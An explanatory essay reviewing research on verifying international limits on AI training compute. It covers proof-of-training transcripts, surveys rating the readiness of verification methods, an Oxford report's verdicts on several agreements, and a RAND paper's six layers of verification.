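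Jia and colleagues argued that forging a proof would take at least as much computation as training the model. That is enough to deter a thief, who gains little from a stolen model if claiming it takes as much computation as training one. It is less effective against a state hiding a forbidden run, which has the true transcript to work from and might be willing to do twice the computation to look innocent. Shavit therefore defined a harder problem, "Proof-of-Training-Transcript", in which the Verifier must be able to check a transcript with little computation, while a convincing forgery must take more computation than anyone could practically do. He offered no solution and wrote that there might be a long way to go.

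Researchers had already shown that forged transcripts could pass the original checks. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) tried to prevent this by requiring the trainer to derive both the initial weights and the order of the data from a hash of the data set. Changing a single bit of the data changes the whole order, which makes it much harder to tailor a false data set to a finished model. The requirement also lets a Verifier distinguish a fresh start from a run that continues an earlier one, and a limit on individual training runs depends on that distinction.

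They also found that a model does unusually well for a while on the examples it has just seen. A Verifier can measure the model's error on the data that the trainer claims to have used between two checkpoints and compare it with the model's error on unseen data. If the model shows no sudden improvement on the claimed data, the trainer probably didn't use that data between those checkpoints. If the Verifier tests 1% of the data, the new checks use 1.3% of the original training compute, although the Verifier still needs to re-execute suspicious segments.

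These checks caught all the published forgeries that would work on a large scale, but Choi and colleagues describe them as "not provably robust" and expect them to miss small falsifications. Such misses matter less for a compute limit than for a ban on certain data, since leaving out 1% of the data understates the training compute by only about 1%. A more serious weakness is that the models tested were small. The main experiments used a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights and 8.8 billion tokens, which comes to about 6.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP by the rule of thumb of 6 × weights × tokens. That is less than a millionth of 10²⁵ FLOP. The researchers also examined published checkpoints of models with up to a billion weights, in which the effect was clearer.

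The method does not cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts at a task, because nobody can fix the order of data that do not exist yet. Baker and colleagues, who adopt re-execution between random checkpoints in their own framework, note a similar restriction. This gap is large because developers now routinely use reinforcement learning to train language models.

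Even if no check is perfect, Shavit sees an advantage for the Verifier in that the owner must commit to a transcript before knowing which tests will follow. The Verifier can also keep some tests secret, as the IAEA does with some of its methods. This might be enough to discourage a covert adversary. But any weakness in the tests lowers the overall probability of detection. If one forged transcript in five passes, the 57% from the earlier example falls to 46%.

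Cryptographers are working on a stronger guarantee using zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. An owner could in principle use them to prove facts about a training run while keeping the model secret. Shavit judged such proofs far too slow for large models. The 2026 survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* still describes proofs of training as substantially harder than proofs about a finished model's output, and recent work as a step beyond toy examples.

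A proof's usefulness also depends on what it proves. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) proposes a proof that a hidden set of weights achieves a stated score on known text, which does not show how many FLOP were used to produce the weights. *Training Witnesses* (2026) instead ties the weights at each step to a continuous record, so that a cheater cannot break the record in only a few places. This would help a Verifier who samples, because a sample is much more likely to catch widespread falsification.

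### What the design leaves unsolved

Choi and colleagues assume that the Verifier may see the data, code and weights and will keep them safe, which rival states would be unlikely to accept. Shavit proposes a "trusted cluster", a set of chips that both sides trust, with no connection to the outside world. The owner loads the real transcript onto it. The cluster checks that the transcript matches the hashes handed over earlier, reruns the chosen segments, and reports only a pass or a fail. It needs hardware similar to the owner's, and Shavit expects such clusters to be quite hard to maintain.

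The firmware has to locate a program's weights in memory, and their location differs from program to program. There is also no simple way to tell whether a chip is training a model or, for example, simulating the climate. Until somebody finds one, Shavit would exempt a fraction of chips from logging, so his guarantee covers only the chips that the Prover allows the Verifier to monitor. In the formula above, exempt chips have the same effect as unregistered ones, even though inspectors know where they are. The exemption also weakens the rule that refusal indicates guilt, since an owner is allowed to keep some chips unmonitored.

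A Verifier must also trust the companies that design the chips and sign the firmware. If a chipmaker secretly helped its own government, the logs could be false from the start. Shavit recommends security components with published designs that rivals can examine, but his paper largely excludes supply-chain sabotage from its scope. Scher and Thiergart think logging weights is probably worth attempting even on existing chips, although it would add more security on chips with strong protections.

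The design also depends on dangerous models continuing to need large training runs on specialized chips. Shavit notes that researchers disagree about this, and that work on training with slower connections might eventually make consumer hardware usable, though training would be substantially slower and more expensive.

Shavit says he is not offering a "comprehensive shovel-ready solution". The sampling formula is ordinary probability and holds if its inputs are right, but his paper contains no experiments to establish them. He recommends, among other next steps, that companies let outsiders practice inspecting chips in their data centers. That would at least replace his guess of 1,000 chips per inspector per year with a measurement.

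## Two surveys of verification methods and their readiness ratings

Shavit worked out a single design in detail. In 2024, two groups of researchers instead surveyed a range of methods for checking compliance with an AI agreement, from satellites to chips that nobody has designed yet, and estimated how much work each one still needed. Scher and Thiergart's survey appeared as a preprint in June 2025, but it is dated November 2024, so its ratings describe the technology of late 2024.

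### Ten methods and whose cooperation they need

Wasil and colleagues want to detect unauthorized training runs and data centers that break the agreed limits. They divide ten methods into three groups by the cooperation each method needs.

Five methods don't require the suspected state's cooperation. Wasil and colleagues call them "national technical means", an arms-control term for such monitoring. Satellites can photograph buildings and measure the heat they give off. Governments can also reward and protect insiders who report violations, estimate how much electricity a site uses, search customs records for unexplained chip imports, and have banks flag large purchases of AI hardware.

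Three methods require the suspected state to admit inspectors. They could compare the identifiers on chips in data centers with a declared list, estimate a chip factory's maximum output from its floor space and machines, or read code and interview staff at AI companies.

The remaining two methods depend on chipmakers. Location tracking would let a Verifier follow each AI chip, and chip-based reporting would make a chip send an alert if its owner used it in a forbidden way, such as by linking it to too many other chips.

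The groups partly depend on one another. A government can stop its citizens from contacting a foreign authority, so Wasil and colleagues suggest regular face-to-face interviews with employees, though the suspected state would have to allow them. They also note that data center inspectors probably can't detect an unauthorized training run unless the chips keep logs of their activity. Verifying a limit on training runs would therefore need help from chipmakers as well as inspectors.

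Wasil and colleagues look for precedents for each method in other fields. One is a case in which three whistleblowers revealed that the bank Merrill Lynch had misused customers' money, which led to a $415 million settlement and $83 million in rewards. Another is the New START treaty, which provided for 18 on-site inspections a year. Such precedents show that governments can run these methods, but they provide little evidence of how often violators escape them, since nobody knows how many frauds went unreported. The closest precedent for chip-based reporting is a line of Nvidia graphics cards that could detect whether their owners were mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum. But Nvidia was trying to control its customers, who are much weaker opponents than a government with its own laboratories.

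Wasil and colleagues assume a determined opponent. They define a verification method as one that could detect a party trying to hide a violation, and they name at least one possible way to evade each of their ten methods. But they found the methods by reading the literature and talking informally to experts, a process they say was "not intended to be systematic". Their summary table lists 12 methods rather than ten because it adds national intelligence services and splits chip-based reporting in two.

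They also sort the methods by whether they need little, some or significant further research, with a short reason for each. Governments have already used whistleblowers and financial intelligence. Inspectors have the necessary expertise, but someone has to decide what standards they should enforce. Energy monitoring exists, but researchers have done little work on what it reveals about data centers and training. Both chip-based methods need further research to develop the hardware.

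These reasons all concern how soon someone could start using a method, not how likely it is to catch a violation. For example, a satellite can already photograph a warehouse, whether or not an analyst can tell what is inside.

### Scher and Thiergart's longer list

Scher and Thiergart organize their methods around three policy goals. The Verifier should be able to locate AI chips, check that known chips are not taking part in a training run above the limit, and confirm that safety tests were done properly on the right model. They chose these goals to show the range of available methods, and they don't claim that an agreement should have these goals. Another table covers methods that could serve other goals, such as controlling how a finished model behaves. The four tables have 114 rows in total, with some repetition.

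The surveys assume that the violator is a state that spends billions of dollars on AI and perhaps billions more on defeating the checks. The goal is to make a violation many times more costly for that state, for example by making a forbidden training run take more than 100 times as long, so that a one-month run would take over eight years. The tables do not show which methods, alone or together, would come close to this.

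### What "High; under two years" measures

Each rating in the tables consists of a grade and a length of time. Scher and Thiergart define the grades as follows:

- **High:** they know of no major technological obstacle, though there may be "some finicky details".
- **Medium:** the method needs some innovation, which fewer than 200 experts could probably achieve in a year.
- **Low:** the method is politically intractable or a very difficult technological project.

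The length of time is their estimate of how long the method would take to design and implement. Both parts of the rating assume strong political support, comparable to the American response to the attacks of September 11, 2001. The authors also assume that, with this support, it would be easy to find the thousands of people needed for implementation. They call these assumptions "very optimistic".

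The estimates therefore run from the date when governments commit to the work. If nobody has worked on a method since Scher and Thiergart rated it at two to five years in 2024, it is still two to five years away, rather than due between 2026 and 2029.

The ratings are the authors' own judgments. Scher did most of the analysis and writing, while Thiergart led the project and contributed ideas for some methods. They reviewed the literature and spoke with experts, but they do not report polling those experts, calculating the time estimates or testing any method. They describe the ratings as quick and preliminary, and have "low confidence" in most of them.

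One of the two surveys lists earlier work on the method beside many of its ratings. For satellite imagery, this work includes the other survey, by Wasil and colleagues, whose own reason for considering satellites ready was that they have monitored states before, so the two surveys are not independent evidence of that readiness. For the sensors that would measure what chips are doing, it lists only the study by Baker and colleagues, which was still unpublished at the time.

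A good rating can hide a lot of uncertainty. One example is a method rated "High; under two years", which Scher and Thiergart call "signatures of high-level chip measures". An inspector gets temporary access to a data center's code and watches the chips do an approved job, such as answering questions with a particular model, while sensors record the chips' power use and network traffic. The inspector uses these recordings to train a classifier, a program that learns to recognize the pattern of that job. The inspector then gives up access to the code and only checks whether later readings still match the pattern. If they don't, or if the data center starts a new kind of work, somebody has to look at the code again.

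Scher and Thiergart define "High" to mean that no major obstacle is known. Yet the key uncertainties they list include which measurements to take and whether each kind of work has a distinctive enough pattern, so they do not yet know that the method works. Their optimism comes from three earlier studies that identified computing jobs from such measurements, but none of those studies involved an owner trying to deceive the classifier. They think a capable state could probably fool an ordinary classifier at an acceptable cost, and they hope that recordings from the state's own machines would make this much harder.

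The method also needs sensors for perhaps a few million chips. In a separate row, Scher and Thiergart estimate one to three years for the sensors, which could be longer than their estimate for the method itself.

The grades are also inconsistent, because only some seem to reflect how useful a method is. A developer's own report of its safety tests gets "High; under a year", although the authors say it provides very little confidence. Classifying a job by the number of chips it uses is neither politically nor technically hard, but it gets "Low; under a year", apparently because it would not work against a state. An agreement to train AI systems to refuse to help break treaties gets "Medium; 1–100? years", which is hard to reconcile with 200 experts working for a year.

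### Eight methods compared

The table below compares eight methods, of which five appear in some form in both surveys. The ratings in brackets are Scher and Thiergart's.

| Method | Usable today | Existing technology that needs adapting | New hardware needed | Cooperation needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite imagery (High, under 1 year) | Yes, for finding large sites | Ways to tell AI data centers from other buildings | None | None |
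| Counting chips at declared sites (High, under 1 year) | Yes | Rules for what inspectors check | None | Entry for inspectors |
| Recognizing training from power use (Medium, under 1 year) | No | Power meters and ways to interpret them | No new chips | Entry to install precise meters |
| Interconnect limits set by network equipment (High, 1–2 years) | No | Network equipment and cameras | No new chips | Entry for inspectors, but no access to code |
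| Activity signatures (High, under 2 years) | No | Classifiers | Sensors in large numbers | Temporary access to code |
| Re-execution of declared training (Medium, 1–5 years) | No, if the parties are rivals | Records of training runs | Possibly new chips for a trusted data center | Full training records |
| Chip location tracking (High, 2–4 years) | No | Measuring how fast a chip replies | Possibly new chips | Chipmakers and chip owners |
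| Secure processors that monitor chips (Medium, 2–5 years) | No | Tamper-proof enclosures | Yes | Chipmakers, or physical access to existing chips |

Location tracking has a good rating but a long timetable. Servers in known places would send a chip a message, and the chip would sign its reply with a secret key. Signals cannot travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so a reply that arrives 10 milliseconds after the message was sent means that the chip is within 1,500 kilometers of the server. This proves the chip's location only if the key stays secret, and Scher and Thiergart do not know whether existing chips could protect their keys from a state. If existing chips can't, Scher and Thiergart think that better ones would take at least two years to develop and test.

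The secure processor in the last row would sit beside an AI chip inside an enclosure that disables the chip if anyone tampers with it. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years. Elsewhere they estimate one to three years for adding such devices to existing chips, and two to five years for the general design. These estimates are longer partly because they include manufacturing and installation. Each side would also have to believe that the other had not built a secret weakness into the processor.

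An interconnect limit lets a small group of chips, perhaps 128, exchange data quickly within the group but only slowly with chips outside it. This is enough for answering questions in text but is meant to be too little for a large training run. Scher and Thiergart give the idea three readiness ratings: less than a year as a difference between training and other work that inspectors could look for, one to two years if inspectors have to set up the limit with network equipment, and three to five years if chipmakers have to build it into new chips. Quoting only the shortest time would make the method sound much closer to ready than it is.

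Only two of the eight methods are usable today. Both help find or count chips, but neither shows what the chips are computing. Every method in the table that could distinguish a forbidden training run from permitted work still needs adapted technology or new hardware.

### When a whole regime would be ready

A Verifier has to carry out several tasks, and often has a choice of methods for each. If work on all of them starts at the same time, the regime is ready when the slowest task has at least one working method:

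time until ready = the longest wait among the tasks, where each task waits only for its fastest adequate method

A list of methods can make an agreement look closer to being verifiable than it is. Suppose an agreement relies on satellites, customs records, whistleblowers and chip counts, each ready within a year, and on a secure processor that will take four years. The average wait is well under two years, but if only the secure processor can check how declared chips are used, nobody can verify the limit on training until it is ready. Adding five more ready methods for finding chips would make the list look better without shortening the four-year wait.

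Similarly, a method's rating can leave out the time needed to develop other methods it depends on. Scher and Thiergart rate "compute accounting" as "Medium; under a year". In this method, the owner of a data center adds up all the work that the Verifier has confirmed and shows that too few chip-hours remain for a forbidden run. The addition is easy, but the Verifier has to confirm the work first. If it does so by re-execution, that technique will take one to five years to develop. Re-execution also needs a data center that both sides trust, for which the estimate is one to six years.

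Even then, the reported and actual computation may not match. In one of Scher and Thiergart's examples, an owner reports a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP, but the chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵ because they repeated some calculations to save memory. If the agreement's limit were 10²⁴ FLOP, this innocent difference of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP would be five times the limit.

Under these ratings, how soon an agreement could be verified also depends on what each side accepts. Inspectors could start counting chips within a year. Scher and Thiergart estimate that in one to two years, inspectors could also read code to check how the chips are used. If the parties refuse to show each other their code, interconnect limits could be ready in the same time, but they are a substitute only if they prevent large training runs, including runs that engineers have adapted to slow connections. If the limits fail, the Verifier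 has to wait for secure processors or for re-execution in a trusted data center, which could take five or six years.

Wide ranges make the date even more uncertain. A regime might need three new technologies, each with a 70% chance of being ready within three years. If their delays are unrelated, the chance that all three are ready by then is only 34%. Scher and Thiergart don't attach probabilities to their ranges, so nobody can do this calculation for a real regime.

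### The authors' reply

Both groups say they are offering overviews. Wasil and colleagues call their work an initial step and suggest that several imperfect methods could compensate for each other's weaknesses, though this depends on whether the methods fail independently. Scher and Thiergart describe theirs as a foundation for further work. They state that the vast majority of their methods still need years of research and development, and they list six kinds of work that have to start early, including secure processors, trusted data centers and the tracking of existing chips.

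This fairly answers anyone who treats the ratings as a schedule, since neither survey combines them into a date for a complete regime. It is a weaker defense of Scher and Thiergart's own conclusion that verifying many agreements is "likely feasible, even if it is needed very soon". Most of the technology is missing, so that conclusion depends on inspectors doing the work instead. Scher and Thiergart assume the political will for this and do not investigate whether governments would have it.

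The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues that building powerful AI under current conditions would most likely kill everyone, published a short version of the survey in March 2026. MIRI's *Summary* omits the grades and times but still separates what inspectors can do from what chips cannot yet do. It describes in-person inspections as possible "almost immediately with current technology", but says remote location checks still need better protection against tampering. MIRI also reports that the market for chips specialized for running finished models has grown since 2024. Such chips could in principle make a ban on large training runs easier to verify, but MIRI warns that a determined state might still manage to train on the current ones.

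## The Oxford report's verdicts for today and for five years ahead

The two surveys rated methods one at a time, but Harack and colleagues judged whole agreements in their Oxford report of July 2025. They gave each agreement one verdict for today and another for after five years of serious effort. For rules about what data centers compute, which include limits on training, the verdicts are "No" for today and "Yes" for after five years.

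The report's 27 authors, who do not necessarily agree with every claim in it, drew on the literature, informal conversations across several fields, and earlier studies that reached similar conclusions. Scher is one of the authors, and the report credits Shavit's design as the main inspiration for much of its content, though it omits his weight snapshots because no chip can take them yet. Its agreement with Shavit and Scher is therefore weaker evidence than an independent study's agreement would be.

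### Verdicts on six agreements

Harack and colleagues sort agreements into five families and give at least one example of each:

| Example agreement | If implemented today | After five years of serious effort |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limitations | Yes, with political limitations |
| Share AI chips | Yes, with political limitations | Yes, with political limitations |
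| Pool resources for an international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate data center computations | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

According to the report's summary, many AI agreements could be verified today, but in the table this applies only to agreements to share or pool something. "Political limitations" means the state giving away chips or knowledge has to accept the risk of misuse. Pooling is rated better because members of a joint institution can see what it does with their contributions. But if a joint project had the exclusive right to build dangerous AI, its members would also have to verify that nobody else was building it, so they would still need to regulate data centers.

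An emergency system needs much the same monitoring as regulation, plus a way to stop dangerous computations. An enemy could misuse this off switch in a war, and if a few states could veto its use, they might block it whenever it was needed. Weapons get the worst verdict because they move around and armed forces are reluctant to reveal how the weapons work, so better technology helps only a little.

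A "Yes" in this table evidently does not mean that a Verifier could catch every kind of violation. Harack and colleagues give the row on knowledge sharing between states a qualified "Yes", even though they think it may be impossible to show that a government has held nothing back.

### The four pessimistic assumptions

The report's deliberate pessimism consists of four assumptions:

- Developers can train a large model across many distant data centers with little loss of efficiency.
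- Algorithms may improve rapidly, so that the same amount of compute produces much more capable models.
- Intelligence agencies and armed forces will use AI for secret work.
- Future treaties may have to regulate even this secret work in detail.

The first assumption has some evidence behind it, since Google trained a version of Gemini across several data centers. Under this assumption, a Verifier cannot concentrate on the largest buildings and must also work out whether computations in different places and at different times belong to the same training run. Rapid algorithmic progress may require the rules to cover ever smaller runs. The two assumptions about secrecy rule out simply letting foreign inspectors read the code.

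Together they also count against a simpler approach, in which states would restrict how chips are connected, as with the interconnect limits in Scher and Thiergart's survey, and inspectors would learn almost nothing about the work on the chips. Harack and colleagues call such mechanisms "blunt". They expect these limits to make very large models slower and more expensive to train, but think they probably can't achieve a true ban. A ban would need controls that examine the computation itself, so the "Yes" for a ban on large training runs depends on the report's main scheme.

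### How the main scheme would check a training run

The goal is for the Prover to keep its computations secret but still be able to prove later exactly what they were, and that there were no others. The Oxford report calls this "verifiable confidential computing", and its authors know of no existing system that achieves it.

To come close to this ideal, the scheme uses the Prover's own data centers and a neutral one, preferably in a third country, which both sides inspect and guard. The neutral data center has the same role as Shavit's trusted cluster. A check would go as follows:

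1. Inspectors compare the hardware and wiring in both places with an agreed plan. Cameras, other sensors and tamper-evident packaging then show whether anyone changes anything, and inspectors return when the Prover replaces parts.
2. Technicians install verification devices in the Prover's network. A practical place is the boundary of each "pod", a group of dozens to hundreds of chips that work together.
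3. During training, each device saves a copy of the traffic for the Prover and sends the Verifier only hashes of it.
4. The Prover later sends the saved data in encrypted form to the neutral data center, where computers check them against the hashes.
5. The Verifier's tests run on these data. Each side can examine the other's code before it runs, but can keep sensitive parts of its own material hidden.
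6. The neutral data center reports the result to both sides and deletes the data.

To check a limit on training compute, a test could add up the operations in the transcript, as in Shavit's design. Harack and colleagues suggest, as Choi and colleagues did, that every new run start from random weights whose source the Verifier can check, to expose runs that secretly continue an old one.

The Verifier could test a random sample of the small jobs on the chips instead of every one. Suppose a forbidden run consists of 1,000 jobs among 100,000 on the Prover's declared chips. By the sampling formula in Shavit's design, a random sample of 298 jobs has a 95% chance of including at least one from the forbidden run. The test must still identify that job as part of a larger run.

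The network devices are the "narrow-purpose verification hardware" in the report's summary. Their advantage is that both sides could understand them completely. An advanced AI chip has tens of billions of transistors in dozens of layers, and nobody knows how to image all of them without destroying the chip, or how to prove that two chips are identical. A simpler device made with older technology could be inspected after manufacture, or the two sides could build it together.

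Alternatively, the hashes could come from the Confidential Computing features in recent AI chips. This would need no new devices in the network, but Nvidia did not design the version in its H100 generation to withstand sophisticated physical attacks. The Oxford report proposes that states could use both methods at once, so that a cheater would have to defeat two separate systems.

A violator can copy a finished model before inspectors react. To help with this, the hardware could optionally encrypt the model with two keys, one from each side, before it leaves the data center. The Prover could not use the model until the model had passed the tests and the Verifier had released its key. If the encryption worked, a forbidden run on declared chips would produce only a file that the Prover could not open. The Prover would have to accept that the Verifier could also delay a lawful model.

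The scheme has several gaps. Chips within a pod exchange so much data that recording all of it would be impractical, and Harack and colleagues leave open how large a pod can be before too much goes unrecorded. They warn that a Prover might still get information past the devices unnoticed. They also say the scheme alone cannot verify computations that use outside tools such as the internet. For example, if a developer trains a model by having it practice on live websites, part of what shapes the model lies outside the monitored hardware.

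Automated tests may also give unclear results. In that case, human assessors could examine the data inside the neutral data center and report only whether the Prover had complied. But the assessors would remember what they saw, so the Oxford report considers restricting their later work and, in extreme cases, having them live in isolation for years. It considers such isolation unworkable in most situations.

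### What five years of serious effort would involve

Harack and colleagues describe the effort mainly as a list of tasks. Researchers would have to find out whether Confidential Computing can resist the most capable attackers, design the network devices, and develop ways to inspect and monitor data center hardware. They would also need a plan for the neutral data center and tests for training data, code and models. Further research would cover movable data centers for armed forces and joint chip manufacturing. Governments should track AI chips more closely and keep AI facilities away from secret military equipment, so that later inspections reveal less.

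The table in the Oxford report assumes five years of work and shows what would be verifiable after it. Elsewhere, the report refers to "a few years", and a footnote states that serious work must start at least one year, and perhaps a few years, before full-scale verification. Evidence for the five-year figure therefore has to come from the separate parts of the scheme.

Hashes and network equipment are mature technologies, and leading AI chips already offer Confidential Computing. New devices outside the chips might take as little as several months of focused work, but new functions inside chips would take years to reach a large share of the world's stock. According to the Oxford report, construction of a neutral data center could plausibly begin immediately.

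The difficulty of securing that data center is the best reason to expect a longer wait. The data center would hold the most valuable secrets of two rivals, and some of the security problems have no publicly known robust solution. According to Harack and colleagues, nobody believes that any civilian AI data center can currently withstand a serious attack by a state with strong cyber capabilities. They expect that reaching that level of security will take years of intense work. Scher and Thiergart estimated that a data center both sides trust would take one to six years, so this part alone could take more than five.

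Some of the work also has to be done in sequence. In an illustrative schedule, design takes two years, joint testing and manufacture take one, and installation takes two, so the devices are in place after five years. If hard security problems extend design to five years, the total becomes eight. There is little historical reason to expect deadlines to be met, since negotiators needed decades to solve the verification problem for the Chemical Weapons Convention.

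Inspections could cause another delay. The scheme starts with a check of all the hardware in each data center, and Harack and colleagues estimate that millions to tens of millions of AI chips are in use worldwide. Shavit guesses that one inspector could check 1,000 chips a year. At that rate, 10 million chips would take 2,000 inspectors five years. Harack and colleagues consider the task feasible with "a reasonable number of inspectors" and refer to Shavit's calculations, but his figures were for inspecting random samples. Checking whole racks at a time might be much faster.

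The table's verdicts are also stated more confidently than the claims in the surrounding text. The Oxford report sees "room for cautious optimism" that at least one of its two technical approaches will work. It calls the neutral data center "a major crux" for the future of AI verification and acknowledges that it may prove infeasible. The "Yes" in the table therefore depends on engineers solving a problem that is still unsolved.

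### Pessimism on four points

The best argument for the report is that each of its four assumptions makes the Verifier's job harder. If decentralized training turns out to be inefficient, a forbidden run needs a large site that satellites can see. If a treaty exempts the armed forces, the neutral data center has fewer dangerous secrets to protect. A scheme that works when all four assumptions are true should therefore also work when some of them are false. This would not hold for a study that relied on large, visible data centers, because one advance in training methods might overturn its conclusion. The report also assumes that the Prover is a covert adversary that will look for ways around the checks.

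This argument requires the scheme to work under all four assumptions, and it is doubtful that it would for secret military computing. Harack and colleagues propose putting military chips in shipping containers. Both sides would inspect a container before the Prover moved it to a secret location, and sensors would then report whether anyone had opened it. The researchers call the idea highly speculative, and they are also unsure whether armed forces would agree to provide hashes of everything their chips do.

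The scheme also needs things that the four assumptions do not cover, above all the Prover's consent. A government would have to admit foreign inspectors, accept verification devices in its data centers, and send encrypted copies of valuable models abroad. The Oxford report states that without political will, AI computations will remain largely unverifiable. It tries to make consent easier by protecting each side's secrets. Consent therefore depends on the same unsolved security problems as the neutral data center, and a technical failure there could also end political support. Even with good security, the United States and China might not accept these terms.

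The Oxford report does not specify how certain a Verifier must be, and leaves this to negotiators. It gives the example of a perfect verification system that covers 80% of the Prover's computing hardware. According to the report, how much the other 20% should worry the Verifier depends on the purpose of the agreement. For a limit on training runs, the 20% would be a serious problem. If the Prover owned a million H100s, the 200,000 outside the system could perform 10²⁵ FLOP in about a day and a half at 40% utilization.

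Chips that the Prover has not declared are outside the scheme. To find them, Harack and colleagues rely on satellites, intelligence agencies and data on electricity use. They add that the supply of chips is finite, so the more of them a Prover declares and accounts for, the fewer it can be hiding, unless it makes chips in secret. These methods could expose false declarations, but Harack and colleagues do not estimate how likely this is.

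The assumptions about decentralized training and algorithms make the Verifier's search for hidden data centers much harder. If training works well across distant sites, the Verifier has to look for small data centers as well as large ones. The report also assumes that AI chips will keep a significant advantage over consumer graphics cards, which narrows the search.

Rapid algorithmic progress could be even more damaging because it continues during the five years of preparation. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year, as in the earlier illustration, it falls by a factor of 243 in five years. A model that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today would then take about 4 × 10²². Ten H100s could train it in four months, and Scher knows of no reliable way to find clusters of about that size. Inspectors might by then be able to verify a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP, but that limit would no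 longer prevent anyone from training a model with the same capabilities.

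## The RAND working paper's six layers of verification

Harack and colleagues based most of their case on one main scheme. Baker and colleagues, also writing in July 2025, identified six separate methods, which they call layers, that an agreement could use together to detect violations. They concluded that states could eventually use these layers to verify rules on large-scale AI training and use. If one layer fails, another might still detect the violation.

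Three of the five authors work at RAND, an American research organization. Baker, who also wrote the study of nuclear agreements, designed the method and wrote most of the text. RAND published it as a working paper, an early version that invites comments and has not had formal peer review or professional editing. The paper has close links to the other studies. Miles Brundage, one of the five authors, also co-wrote the Oxford report, and Harack, Shavit, Scher and Thiergart all gave feedback or discussed the work with the authors.

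### Scope and method

The six layers are meant for AI projects that use thousands of high-end AI chips for several months. At 40% utilization, 3,000 H100s perform about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days, so the scope starts at roughly 10²⁵ FLOP. Baker and colleagues explain that a much lower threshold might force inspectors to monitor consumer hardware. One hundred high-end gaming cards have the computing power of about 33 H100s, so a Verifier that wanted to know what every few dozen AI chips were doing would also have to check that nobody had secretly assembled 100 gaming cards. Koopmanschap and Barten leave gaming cards out of their survey too, and they don't settle whether anyone could use them to break an agreement.

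The paper therefore offers little support for verifying a limit far below 10²⁵ FLOP. It also does not address enforcement or which organization should do the checking.

To find candidate mechanisms, the authors read earlier proposals for AI, looked at methods from arms control and domestic regulation, and considered what physical traces AI computing leaves. They then assessed each mechanism against a major government determined to cheat. When they found a weakness, they changed the design and assessed it again, until any further step "appeared to require a substantial research project of its own".

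They also interviewed 18 experts in computer security, hardware, machine learning, AI policy and international relations. They found the experts through their own contacts, papers they had read and other interviewees, and asked them to point out errors and gaps or to answer narrow technical questions. This is a reasonable way to catch mistakes in a design on paper, but nobody built a device or tried to defeat one. The authors considered each mechanism's detection probability, false alarms, secrecy, setup time and cost, but published no detection probability for any layer.

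### Four subgoals

The framework starts from the IAEA's practice of checking that a state's declaration is both correct and complete. Baker and colleagues extend this into four claims, or subgoals, that the Verifier has to confirm:

- The Prover really did the training and other work that it declared.
- The declared work complies with the rules.
- The declared chips did no other large-scale work.
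- The Prover has no large undeclared clusters, either inside known data centers or elsewhere.

If all four claims are true, the Prover cannot have committed a large violation. This follows logically from the claims, whatever technology the Verifier uses.

Some rules need fewer checks. For a cap on the computing power a state may own, checking the last claim is enough. A limit on training runs involves all four claims, although checking the second then mostly means adding up operations. The Verifier could also skip a detailed check of other declared work if it could confirm that none of it was training.

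Small violations could add up across subgoals, so the authors suggest a safety margin, such as looking for violations half as large as the one the agreement forbids.

### Three layers of technology and three of people

Each layer is a set of similar mechanisms that covers all four subgoals, so a fully working layer could in principle verify an agreement by itself. Three of the layers monitor the chips:

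| Layer | Is the declared work accurate? | Does it comply? | Did the chips do anything else? | Are there undeclared clusters? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips sign certificates of their work | Chips run the tests | Certificates cover all work | Chips refuse forbidden work |
| Network taps | Compare data traffic with the declaration | Trusted chips run the tests | Look for unexplained traffic | Track chips from the factory, or use servers that refuse forbidden work |
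| Analog sensors | Re-execute samples | Trusted chips run the tests | Compare power use with the declaration | Same as for network taps |

The on-chip layer relies on "secure boot", a feature that lets a chip start only with approved system software. That software would sign a certificate for each job, recording which code and data produced which model. This is the only technical layer that would monitor the computation directly, since taps and sensors provide only indirect evidence from outside.

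The main difficulty is that a state might defeat the chip's protections. One hardware security expert told the authors that researchers had broken every dedicated security module they had obtained. Intel reported that 55 vulnerabilities were discovered in 2024 across its own and AMD's technologies of this kind. Hardware flaws usually can't be repaired after manufacture, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Baker and colleagues therefore doubt that the security features of current and next-generation AI chips will be robust enough.

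Network taps avoid this problem because engineers can design them for security and add them to existing chips. The best place for a tap would be between individual chips, but that would require redesigning some of the most advanced equipment in the data center. Taps between servers would be easier to build but would capture less traffic. Data might still flow through them at 100 gigabytes per second, which fills a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so they would probably have to save random samples. The Verifier would have to establish from these samples that the chips ran only the declared program, which the authors call "an unsolved problem".

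Analog sensors measure physical quantities such as power use. The Verifier would use them to estimate how long the chips were active and compare this with the time the declared work should have taken. Such estimates can be far off. Suppose an owner runs 1,000 H100s for 30 days, or 720,000 chip-hours, at 40% utilization, and truthfully declares 1.04 × 10²⁴ FLOP. To avoid underestimating a skilled cheat, the Verifier assumes that the chips could have reached 50%. At that rate, the declared work takes only 576,000 chip-hours, which leaves 144,000 unexplained, enough for another 2.6 × 10²³ FLOP. With 100,000 chips, the unexplained amount would be 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than twice that of a 10²⁵ FLOP run.

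Better models of utilization and power use would reduce this margin, and the Verifier could help honest owners run their chips more efficiently. But Baker and colleagues expect the two off-chip layers, taps and sensors, to be most useful where a small undeclared fraction of computing is not a major concern. High precision might also require a device for every chip, which would mean manufacturing and installing millions.

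The other three layers are whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence work. Each can serve all four subgoals, because almost any violation will involve someone who knows about it. In one version of a whistleblower program, all relevant employees would make regular visits of equal length to an office that the Verifier controls, so that a visit would not reveal who had reported something.

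A violation is much more likely to be reported if many people know about it. The published lists of contributors name 287 people for OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 for Google DeepMind's Gemini. If 300 people knew about a violation and each independently had a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 95%. With 20 people it would be only 18%, and a government would choose those 20 for their loyalty. The authors rate the effectiveness of all three personnel layers as unclear. They add that AI systems may take over more of the engineering, which would leave fewer people to report a violation, although some would probably remain as managers and data center staff.

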